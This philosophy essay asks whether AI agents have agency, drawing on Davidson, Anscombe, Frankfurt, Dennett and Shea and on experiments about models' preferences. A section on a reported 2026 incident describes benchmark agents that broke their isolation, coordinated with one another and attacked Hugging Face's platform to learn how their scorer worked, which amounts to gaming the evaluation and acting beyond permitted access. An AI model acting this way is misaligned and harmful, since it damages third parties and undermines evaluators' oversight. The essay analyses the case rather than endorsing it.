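# Can AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense? Embodiment, emotion and responsibility

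## What do philosophers mean by agency, and what do engineers mean by an AI agent?

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely having things happen in or to one. Diving into a lake is an action, whereas slipping on the bank and falling in is not. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes the difference, and the modern debate grew largely out of work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers use the term "AI agent" for a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out toward a goal. Today it usually consists of a language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further as an assistant) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A system can meet this definition whether or not it has agency in the sense in which people and animals have it.

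For example, a developer has a program that turns written dates into calendar entries, and one of its tests fails. She tells a coding agent to find the fault and fix it. The agent searches the project's files, opens the one that reads dates and runs the test. The error message shows that the program read "03/04" as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent swaps the order of day and month and runs all the tests. The first now passes, but a test for American dates fails. The agent then makes the order depend on the user's country. Every test passes, and the agent writes a short summary for the developer.

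Engineers ordinarily use all those verbs, but that doesn't establish that the agent acted. The whole episode was also a series of electrical events in a data centre, and so was the original fault, which nobody would call an action. What would have to be true of the edit for it to be something the agent did, and not just something that happened in a computer?

### Davidson: reasons as causes

Most philosophers of action start from Davidson's 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, which describes an action as an event that a reason causes. The reason combines a "pro-attitude", Davidson's broad term for desires, urges, goals and moral views, with a belief that the action would serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to a barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. His desire and belief cause the trip and make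 it reasonable from his point of view.

The second claim was the controversial one, because philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. Davidson challenged them to explain how a person can have two reasons for an action but act on only one. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. That desire and belief would justify the trip too, yet he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that the haircut explanation is the true one because only that reason caused the trip.

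The same challenge applies to the edit. The new line might correct the order of day and month and also match the project's preferred style. Either would be a good reason for writing it. If Davidson is right, nobody can tell from the edit alone which was the agent's reason, or whether it had one, because that depends on what went on inside the system.

Davidson also held that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who flips a switch to turn on a light may unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still that person's action, because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which was intentional. By this rule, if the coding agent's first edit was an action at all, then breaking the American dates was also the agent's action, though an unintentional one. Davidson thought that every action comes down to a bodily movement: "we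 never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". A coding agent has no limbs, and its nearest equivalent to a bodily movement is producing text.

Later versions of the theory put an intention between the reason and the movement. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone who wants clean teeth and believes a dentist could clean them will not go to the dentist until they form the intention to go. Once they have formed it, they can stop deliberating and make other plans that treat the intention as fixed. Davidson came to agree that intentions are more than beliefs and desires.

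### The nervous climber

The theory must also require that the mental states cause the event in the right way. Davidson showed why with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would justify letting go, and they cause his hands to let go, but he does not do it intentionally, and arguably he does not do anything at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

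A coding agent could have a similar accident. Suppose it writes in its working notes that clearing a certain cache would make a failing test pass. The notes grow until they fill the disk, and the operating system automatically clears the cache. A state that favoured clearing the cache has caused it to be cleared, but the agent never gave the command.

Some philosophers argue that the climber's movement was not an action because it was not sensitive to the facts. His fingers would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a latch fastened it to his hips, whereas the movement in a real action responds to such facts. Others require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, with no attack of nerves in between. None of these repairs to the causal theory has won general agreement, and Davidson doubted that anyone could reduce action to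 a formula of this kind. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up the causal theory altogether, because the deviant cases all involve a lack of control and control is what makes something an action. He concedes that an intuition about control does not by itself refute the theory. Its defenders can try to explain control in causal terms, which is the purpose of the repairs.

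The coding agent does rather well on sensitivity alone. When the American test failed, the next edit took account of the failure, and a different error message would probably have led to a different edit. The agent therefore seems to meet the part of the causal theory that has given philosophers the most trouble better than it meets the other part, since it is doubtful whether anything in the system deserves to be called a "belief" or a "desire".

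### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person who answers "For no particular reason" is still acting intentionally, but one who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, and the action was not intentional under the description used in the question.

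Her best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down on the handle of a pump. He moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps the water, which is contaminated, to poison the people in the house. He wants them dead because he thinks it will bring about world peace. Each of these answers to the question "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing, and together they show the order of means and ends that makes the arm movement the action it is.

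Anscombe added the condition that an agent knows what she is doing without observing it. Someone writing on a blackboard knows what she is writing without watching her hand, while anyone else has to look. Anscombe compared this knowledge, which she called practical knowledge, to a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with the list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, the detective should correct his list. If the shopping list differs, the shopper has made the mistake, and it is "in the performance". Practical knowledge is like the shopping list because it sets the standard that the action has to meet.

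Coding agents produce both kinds of list. Many write a plan before they start, and an edit to the wrong file departs from that plan. They also write summaries afterwards from the record of their steps, much as a detective would. If asked why it changed the line, the agent will give a chain of answers: to correct the order of day and month, to make the test pass, because the developer asked. It is hard to tell whether those answers express the reasons that shaped the edit or are just a plausible commentary on it. Anscombe saw a version of this problem in people. She imagined that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job, and she asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say.

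In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney deny that machines have agency. They argue that people learn to give reasons in a community whose members can understand and challenge those reasons, and that an AI system only simulates this. Their argument assumes that AI systems lack consciousness without defending that premise, so a reader who is unsure of it has little reason to accept their conclusion.

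Philosophers dispute the knowledge condition. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He may not know whether he is succeeding, yet if all ten come out, he has made them intentionally. One argument for the condition is that people can deny acting intentionally by saying "I did not know I was doing that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply signals a complete lack of awareness, so at most it shows that intentional action requires at least some awareness, which is a much weaker requirement than knowledge.

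### Frankfurt's spider

Both accounts take a reasoning adult as their model. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that the difference between acting and having something happen to you also appears in much simpler creatures. A spider walking across a table moves its legs. If someone picks it up and jiggles it, the legs move but the spider does not move them. The teaching notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his argument as follows. A spider's life includes both actions and mere happenings, and the contrast between them is the same as in human life. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Therefore it cannot explain the contrast in people either.

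Frankfurt proposed replacing prior causes with guidance, which is control over a movement while it happens. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to step in. For Frankfurt, behaviour has a purpose when something is ready to make adjustments that keep the behaviour on course.

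The claim that the contrast is the same in both cases is the step most open to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a possible reply for causal theorists, which is that Davidson's theory describes one important kind of agency, the intentional kind, and spiders have another. Frankfurt also had to distinguish guidance by the agent from guidance by some part of the agent. For example, pupils widen in the dark and narrow in the light, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye makes this adjustment, not the person.

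That distinction is hard to apply to software. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a computer with belief-like and desire-like states. In a certain situation, one of its desires has an 80 per cent chance of being suppressed and a 20 per cent chance of guiding its behaviour. Neither the surroundings nor the designer fixes the outcome. O'Brien argues that it is still unclear whether the computer itself is in control or is just where the process happens. Critics raise the same objection to causal theories of human action. If mental events cause bodily events, they argue, the person seems to play no part. Defenders answer that the mental events are the person's own thoughts, and that nothing more is needed. If they are right about people, O'Brien's doubt about the computer cannot rest only on the fact that its behaviour comes from events among its parts.

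### Minimal, intentional and reflective agency

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces much of this trouble to philosophers taking human intentional action as their model. This makes it hard to say what simpler forms of agency are, and not only what they lack. The alternative is to distinguish levels of agency, as the philosopher Jeff Sebo did in May 2026 at a symposium of IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. Facal (2026) summarises his scheme in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

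Minimal agency is goal-directed interaction with an environment, with some capacity to adapt on one's own. It needs no beliefs or reflection, and the usual example is a bacterium. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers. Sebo calls the highest level rational agency, but "reflective agency" is a clearer name, since acting on a belief and a desire is already rational in a modest sense. A reflective agent can assess its own beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she did not is assessing her own desire, which a dog that wants a biscuit presumably does not do.

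O'Brien imagines a bee that heads for nectar whenever it senses some nearby, however much evidence it has of a barrier in between. She doubts that this bee is an intentional agent. She does attribute intentional agency to a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when it sees a large dog approach, then waits for the dog to leave. She also attributes it to a child who stops reaching for an apple because she thinks that it is her friend's and that taking it would be wrong. Fear changes the cat's behaviour, whereas the child treats a fact as a reason and can see herself as open to criticism.

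By Sebo's wording, the coding agent arguably has minimal agency, since it works toward a goal, affects its files and adapts to the results. Enactive philosophers, who tie agency to a living body that maintains itself, would deny it even that. Whether it has intentional agency depends on what it takes to have a belief. The case is easy to make if it is enough that attributing beliefs to the agent successfully predicts its behaviour, as in Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", but much harder if the right internal states are necessary. As for reflection, the agent dropped its first idea when the American test failed, which resembles revising a belief, but it did not consider whether passing tests was a goal worth having.

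The levels are ordered this way because in living things the higher capacities build on the lower ones. Software may not acquire them in that order. A language model can write a page weighing its own reasons and still lack the metabolism that some philosophers require even for a bacterium's agency. This is one reason to describe agency along several separate dimensions, as *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) recommends. Sebo advised asking which capacity matters for the question at hand rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents.

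### The engineers' loop

Engineers use a less demanding definition, in which an agent is any system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. At each step the system receives an observation and uses a rule, called its policy, to select an action. The action changes the environment, and that change produces the next observation. If *h* is the history of everything the system has observed and done so far, the policy π assigns a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each available action *a*. A thermostat is an agent in this sense. Its observation is the temperature, its actions are switching the heating on and off, and its policy is a single rule. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the system adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. A system can meet this definition without wanting the reward or representing the goal.

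A language model by itself is not much of an agent. It takes in text, assigns probabilities to what might come next, produces a continuation one small piece at a time, and then stops. An ordinary computer program around it, which engineers often call a scaffold or harness, supplies the rest of the loop.

In the case of the faulty dates, the harness first gives the model a text containing the developer's request and a list of tools, with the format for using each one. The model's output includes a request, in that format, to search the files. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and gives the model the longer text. The model's next output is a request to open a file. The cycle repeats through the test run, the error message and the two edits, until the model produces an answer without a tool request or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The model is the policy,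 the growing text is the history, and the files and test programs are the environment.

The numbers that make up the model normally stay fixed during the task, so the model does not learn from the failed test as an animal would. Its only memory of the test is the text it receives with each call. If the harness removed the error message before the next call, the model would have no trace of the failure. When a long task produces more text than the model can take in, the harness summarizes it, or the agent keeps notes in a file and rereads them later.

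It is therefore unclear what the word "agent" refers to. The model only selects the actions, the harness only carries them out, and the record that connects the steps is a text that anyone could edit. Clémence Bergerot, a researcher on reinforcement learning, made a related point at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal, she said that reinforcement learning captures a rudimentary form of agency, but that designers specify the goals and the architecture defines the boundary between the agent and its environment. Engineers can draw that boundary wherever it is convenient, but a philosopher who asks whether the agent itself guided the edit needs it to be in a particular place.

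### Intentionality, intention and the feeling of control

Two confusions of vocabulary cause trouble in arguments about machines. The first is between intentionality and intention. In the philosophy of mind, intentionality means being about something. A belief that the test fails is about the test and a fear of dogs is about dogs, but neither is an intention. An intention is also about something, namely what one means to do, but it commits one to doing it as well. So if researchers found a state inside a language model that was truly about calendar dates, they would have evidence of intentionality, but they would still have to show that the model intended to correct a date. The two are harder to keep apart because philosophers of action also use "intentionality" for the quality of being done on purpose.

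The second confusion is between agency and the feeling of being in control. Haggard (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the experience of controlling an action, the facts about who did what, and the judgment a person makes about those facts. The experience can be wrong in either direction. People with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, reach for nearby objects but experience the movements as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence over.

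Psychologists can measure the experience indirectly. In one experiment, participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They judged the key press to be slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when either happened alone, so the two seemed closer together in time. The effect was absent when the movement was passive. One leading explanation is that the brain uses a copy of each command to the muscles to predict what will follow, and that a match between prediction and result produces the sense of agency. A program can also compare predicted and actual results, but that alone would not show that it feels anything. Even if it feels nothing, it may still have acted, since people can act without the feeling. When the coding agent ends its summary with "I corrected the date order", the sentence has the form of a judgment about who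 did what, and it could be true of a system that experiences nothing.

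## Do AI agents have beliefs, desires and intentions?

When the coding agent swapped day and month, the developer might naturally have said that it believed the order was wrong and wanted the test to pass. On Davidson's theory, the edit was an action only if something like this was true. Philosophers have two main ways of deciding whether it was. Instrumentalists ask whether we can predict what a system does by attributing beliefs and desires to it, while realists ask whether the edit was produced by internal states that represent the date order and the goal.

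### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. For example, a good chess player who assumes that a chess program knows the rules and wants to win can narrow thirty legal moves down to two or three, whereas hardly anyone could predict the program's next move from its circuits.

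For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He was uneasy about being called an instrumentalist, since he thought the patterns this strategy picks out are real, but his test depends only on behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that summarises his chapter "True Believers", concludes that people should ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, with the information they have, instead of debating whether AI systems will "be agents".

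Describing a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing it is at 18 adds little, because the design stance gives the same prediction more simply. This kind of description is more useful for the coding agent. Nobody can work out its next edit from the billions of numbers in the model, but someone who knows the developer's request and has read the error message can make a good guess.

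People adopt the intentional stance very easily, so their doing so is weak evidence of a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel in which triangles and circles move about. Viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. Many users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, also credited it with understanding. To pass Dennett's test, the viewers' story would have to predict what a triangle would do if the scene were different. It would fail, because the film-makers had fixed the triangle's path and the triangle would have done nothing new.

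### What realists want to find

Realists think that a system could pass any behavioural test without having a mind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict its replies as well as a person's, yet nothing in the machine would represent the topic or draw an inference. The machine would be too large to fit in the universe, which makes the example less worrying in practice, but it is meant to show that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

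A realist would credit the coding agent with a belief about the date order only if it had an internal state that differed according to whether the program reads the day or the month first. The state would have to guide the edit, so that changing the state but not the prompt would change the edit. The agent should also be able to use the state for other purposes, such as answering the developer's questions about the fault. A desire would require a state that represents the test passing and steers the agent toward whatever would make it pass.

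Researchers can look for such states with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate some quantity from a network's internal activity. If the probe works, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the state and see whether the network's behaviour changes, as they have done with emotion-like states.

### Shea on unity of purpose

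Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists have left out a requirement for some unity of purpose. He starts from instrumentalism, which attributes goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour. An instrumentalist can't attribute goals to a system whose behaviour has no coherent pattern, so instrumentalism already requires some coherence.

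A realist account does not require a system's goals to be compatible. It identifies each representation by facts about that state and its role in processing, so a system could have accurate representations of many conflicting goals and be very good at calculating how to reach each of them. More sophisticated machinery makes the problem worse, because a system with more goals and more ways of pursuing them has more opportunities to undermine its own efforts. Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency should also require mechanisms that keep a system's representations consistent and its behaviour directed at compatible ends.

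His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants the respect of his friends, who would think less of him if he gorged himself. Suppose he passes up the hot food for their sake, then ten minutes later piles his plate high in front of them. Each choice might be well calculated for the goal that mattered most to him at the time, but he has missed the hot food and lost their respect anyway. He needed a fairly stable view of how much food was worth how much embarrassment, which might have led him to take one modest plate.

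A language model can get into the same trouble. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to cut a grant application to under ten pages and to make sure it answers every question on the form. The agent counts eleven pages and deletes the passage on data storage. It then checks the form, finds the question about data storage unanswered and puts the passage back. The application is eleven pages again, so the agent deletes the passage again. At every step it cites one of the researcher's goals and chooses an effective means to it, but after forty steps the application is unchanged. The model may represent both goals well, but the system lacks anything that would make it look for an edit that serves both, such as trimming every passage a little.

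An agent can have good reason to reverse a step. The coding agent gave up its first edit because the American test had shown that the edit was wrong. The grant agent, however, gets no new information between one deletion and the next. Part of the problem may be that the harness dropped the reason for the deletion from the record. Recording that reason in a notes file could break the cycle. Shea allows that engineers may supply coherence through architecture as well as training, so the mechanism that unifies an AI agent's purposes could be partly outside the model.

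One might object that coherence makes an agent more effective without making it more of an agent. A person who keeps ruining his own plans still acts each time. Shea can accept much of this, because he treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions and says that substantial incoherence is normal in people. But his argument then gives no threshold below which a system stops being an agent. It also leaves open whether the coherent purposes are the system's own, a question he takes up elsewhere.

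### Are models' preferences stable?

If Shea is right, both camps should care whether models' preferences stay the same from one occasion to the next. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started much of the current debate. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because many models favour an option merely for its position.

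They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

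The formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would put a quarter of all triples in a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is the kind of evidence a realist asks for, but it did not establish that the models used this information when they chose.

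Other researchers found that small changes to a question could change models' answers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), prompts in the imperative seemed to make models favor whichever option came first. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Across eight descriptions of the scenario, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that putting 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average.

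People's judgments can also shift with wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, reports a small survey in which participants scored prompts that meant the same but were worded differently. The average scores moved by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The survey covered only two pairs of prompts, and only one of the shifts was statistically significant, so it gives no firm human baseline. But it suggests that sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that a system lacks preferences, unless people lack them too.

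A more serious challenge comes from changing the task in which the question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) reused the Mazeika method with 50 outcomes and five models. Sometimes the models answered the question on its own, and sometimes they had to answer it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Including a companion experiment on countries, the researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

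The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved to a significantly different rank in at least one comparison between contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money is worth one life, were even less stable. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, preventing a change to the AI's own values ranked above preventing one death there when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. When it was writing a news article, this was true for none of the regions.

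These shifts were much larger than rewording could explain. In the experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues examined the open model that context had affected most. Changing the context produced significant differences in its choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing the prompt.

But such a shift may not be a change in the model's preferences. A speechwriter who works for two candidates will choose different examples for each without changing her own politics, and a model writing a Reddit post may likewise choose what such a post would contain. The experiment was not designed to separate a change in preference from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. It does undermine any claim to have determined a model's exact values from a single question asked without context. For instance, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o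 would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but that figure may hold only in the setting that produced it.

### From choosing to doing

All these experiments used imaginary outcomes, so a model's choice had no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose a shorter or longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing 10 or 20 words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among jobs of equal length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

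In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, and more capable models again produced fewer cycles. A parallel experiment with professional tasks gave weaker support. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong bias toward one position, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They argue that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but some of the apparent growth in coherence may just be a declining habit of picking the first option.

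Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. An instrumentalist will accept that as long as the disposition helps predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether it does in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in the usual way, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low.

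If the rankings recorded desires, we would expect the models to do better work for outcomes they ranked higher. But the work done for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of the time.

The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, in which case a desire would give them no reason to try harder. But they did respond to some equally fictional prizes. Work that would supposedly fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of its comparisons against work with no stated cause. The simplest reading is that the rankings show which outcome a model judges to be better, and that this judgment has little effect on its work. A desire ordinarily includes both the judgment and the motivation to act on it.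 The choices in Wang and colleagues' experiments are closer to desires, because they determined what the models did next.

### Is the model only playing a character?

Simon Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman have argued for model desires from interpretationism, the view that a being has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. This view is closely related to Dennett's. Someone who supposes that a chatbot wants to help the user and avoid causing harm can predict much of its behaviour, including how it will handle new requests. Someone who supposes that it wants only to predict the next word can predict almost nothing about what that word will be, so this is a worse interpretation, however accurately it describes the model's early training.

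The usual objection is that the model is playing a character. An actor who plays Hamlet does not want to kill anybody, although the desire to kill Claudius would predict much of what he does on stage. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan has recommended describing chatbots in terms of role play. A model that is a helpful assistant in one conversation can be a rude pirate in the next if the user asks, and it seems odd to suppose that a single sentence changed its desires.

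The actor, however, also behaves in ways that make sense only if he has desires that Hamlet lacks. He looks out for the trapdoor, stops if a colleague is hurt and goes home after the show. An interpretationist can therefore look for similar behaviour in the model. If a pattern persists whether the model plays the assistant or the pirate, the deeper desires belong to whatever shows that pattern. If there is no such pattern, the interpretationist can assign the desires to the character for as long as the model keeps playing it. Where a model has tools, the character's desires have real effects, as when an agent playing a saboteur deletes a company's files.

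Wang and colleagues think that their results fit poorly with the idea that models just act out the persona their developers chose. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant would not avoid tedious work. But a dislike of tedium is also very common in human writing, so the models may have learned it as part of another role. The researchers had no access to the models before assistant training, so they could not tell which stage of training had produced the preference. For a realist, whether the persona objection succeeds depends on the model's internal workings. The assistant's goals might be the states that guide the behaviour, or they might serve some more general goal, such as producing whatever the prompt seems to call for.

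### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave philosophers a real case to debate. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. A large group of the agents attacked the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

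According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already get the right answers by a forbidden method, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have just submitted the answers.

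This explanation depends heavily on the false belief. The attack was pointless given how the scorer actually worked, and it makes sense only as a response to how the agents thought the scorer worked. This is a standard reason for attributing beliefs to people. If a man runs to catch a train that has been cancelled, we explain his running by saying he believes the train is about to leave.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that a statement such as "they wanted the grader's code" supports counterfactuals that people can test, although nobody knows whether any inner state corresponds to it. The history of the case supports the claim about testing. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an early account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described an AI that thought the company's servers might hold the answer key. If the agents had wanted the answer key, we would expect them to lose interest once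 they could produce the answers themselves. But they could do so within hours of setting up their message board on 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. A desire to understand the scorer fits this sequence much better.

The revised explanation predicts that a new group of agents would submit the answer and not attack Hugging Face if they learned at the outset that the scorer checked only the answer. A similar test for intention is to ask what an agent would do if it already had what it was supposedly after. Agents that attacked to get the scorer's code should have no reason to attack if someone gives it to them. If they still attacked, getting the code was not their purpose, or not their only purpose.

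It is harder to say what a single agent wanted. The obvious goal is to pass its own exercise, but some agents took part in experiments that risked their own failure and produced information for the others. METR found that some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer. In that situation, either a selfish agent with nothing to lose or an agent that cared about the group might take part. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to check whether agents that still expected to pass took the same risks.

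*Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026), a blog post, argues that press reports exaggerated the models' agency and hid the part played by the people who train and test them. AI companies deliberately build models that keep going when a task is hard, and such an agent, given an impossible exercise, will look for another way to pass. This is a good explanation of why such agents exist, and it is compatible with explaining their actions by beliefs and desires. Evolution explains why people like sugar, but a person's taste for sugar still explains why they opened the biscuit tin. Similarly, the agents' mistake about the scorer helps explain why they chose this company at that moment, which their training does not explain.

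An instrumentalist could therefore accept that the agents had beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as long as explaining their behavior that way keeps passing tests. A realist needs evidence that METR did not have. METR worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning, and it had to rely on AI agents that it called often unreliable to read much of this material. The written reasoning is promising evidence because each step of an agent's work depends on the text of earlier steps, so a sentence about the scorer could well have influenced what the agent did next. But that sentence could have had this influence without accurately explaining why the agent acted. To settle the realist's question, researchers would have to find a state in the network that represents the scorer's code as something to obtain, suppress it, and see whether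 the attack still happens.

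## Must an agent have goals of its own?

If the developer keeps asking the coding agent why it swapped day and month, its answers end with her request. Many philosophers think that this is where an AI agent differs from a person or an animal. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A genuine agent acts for purposes of its own.
2. An AI agent's purposes come from its makers and users.
3. Therefore, an AI agent is not a genuine agent in that sense.

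The argument does not depend on whether AI agents have beliefs and intentions. Someone could accept that the coding agent believed the order was wrong and intended to correct it, and still hold that it was only carrying out the developer's purpose. Coherence would not answer the argument either, because a system could meet Shea's demand for unity of purpose even if all its purposes were someone else's.

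Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a researcher at McGill University, defended a version of the argument at the IVADO symposium. Facal reports that he described agency as having three dimensions: agents interact with their environment, adapt to it, and direct themselves by pursuing their own ends within the limits of their environment. He said that AI agents interact and adapt, but that people assign their goals. In the discussion, participants generally agreed with him about the goals of current systems, but not about what this implies for agency.

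Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature from things that people make. In the terms of *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), an oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because that is what it is to be an oak, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that. An AI system is like the bed, because its objectives come from training, deployment and the institutions around it. Its silicon conducts electricity by nature, but people determine what the conducting is for. However, a bed doesn't do anything, so the comparison makes the argument look easier than it is. The coding agent changed its plan when the American test failed, which raises the question of whether its purpose still comes only from outside it, as a bed's does.

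The answer also depends on what "of its own" means. It can mean that a goal began in the agent or that the goal matters to the agent, and either can be true without the other.

### Shea on purposes of one's own

Nicholas Shea defended the contrast in November 2026 in *Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own*, and he summarises the result in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea 2026). He argues that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that the two kinds of purpose are fundamentally different. AI agents currently act for purposes that others impose on them, while organisms have purposes of their own. This conclusion supports the premise about where AI agents' purposes come from. It does not require the further claim that only a being with its own purposes is a genuine agent, since Shea says that AI agents *act* for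 imposed purposes.

Shea's central idea is that in nature purposes arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and that this does not happen in current AI systems. In other work, he describes natural selection and learning as processes that, over time, lead systems to produce certain outcomes robustly, that is, in varied conditions and despite obstacles. This suggests how the synergy could arise.

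A jay buries acorns in autumn and finds them again in winter, coming from different directions and searching under leaves or snow. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the plain sense that many different routes lead to the same result. But the result also helps explain the behaviour. Finding acorns kept this jay alive last winter, which is part of the reason it is still here looking for them. The jay also learns to repeat ways of searching that work, and its ancestors found enough food to breed, unlike many of their rivals. Nobody outside this process had to decide that the digging was for food. A glacier also reaches the valley reliably, but reaching the valley doesn't help explain why glaciers move downhill.

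The coding agent has nothing like this while it works on the dates. The model does not learn from the task, so it will be just as ready to fix dates tomorrow whether the test passes or fails. To explain why it aims to pass tests, we have to mention the company that trained it and the developer who gave it the job.

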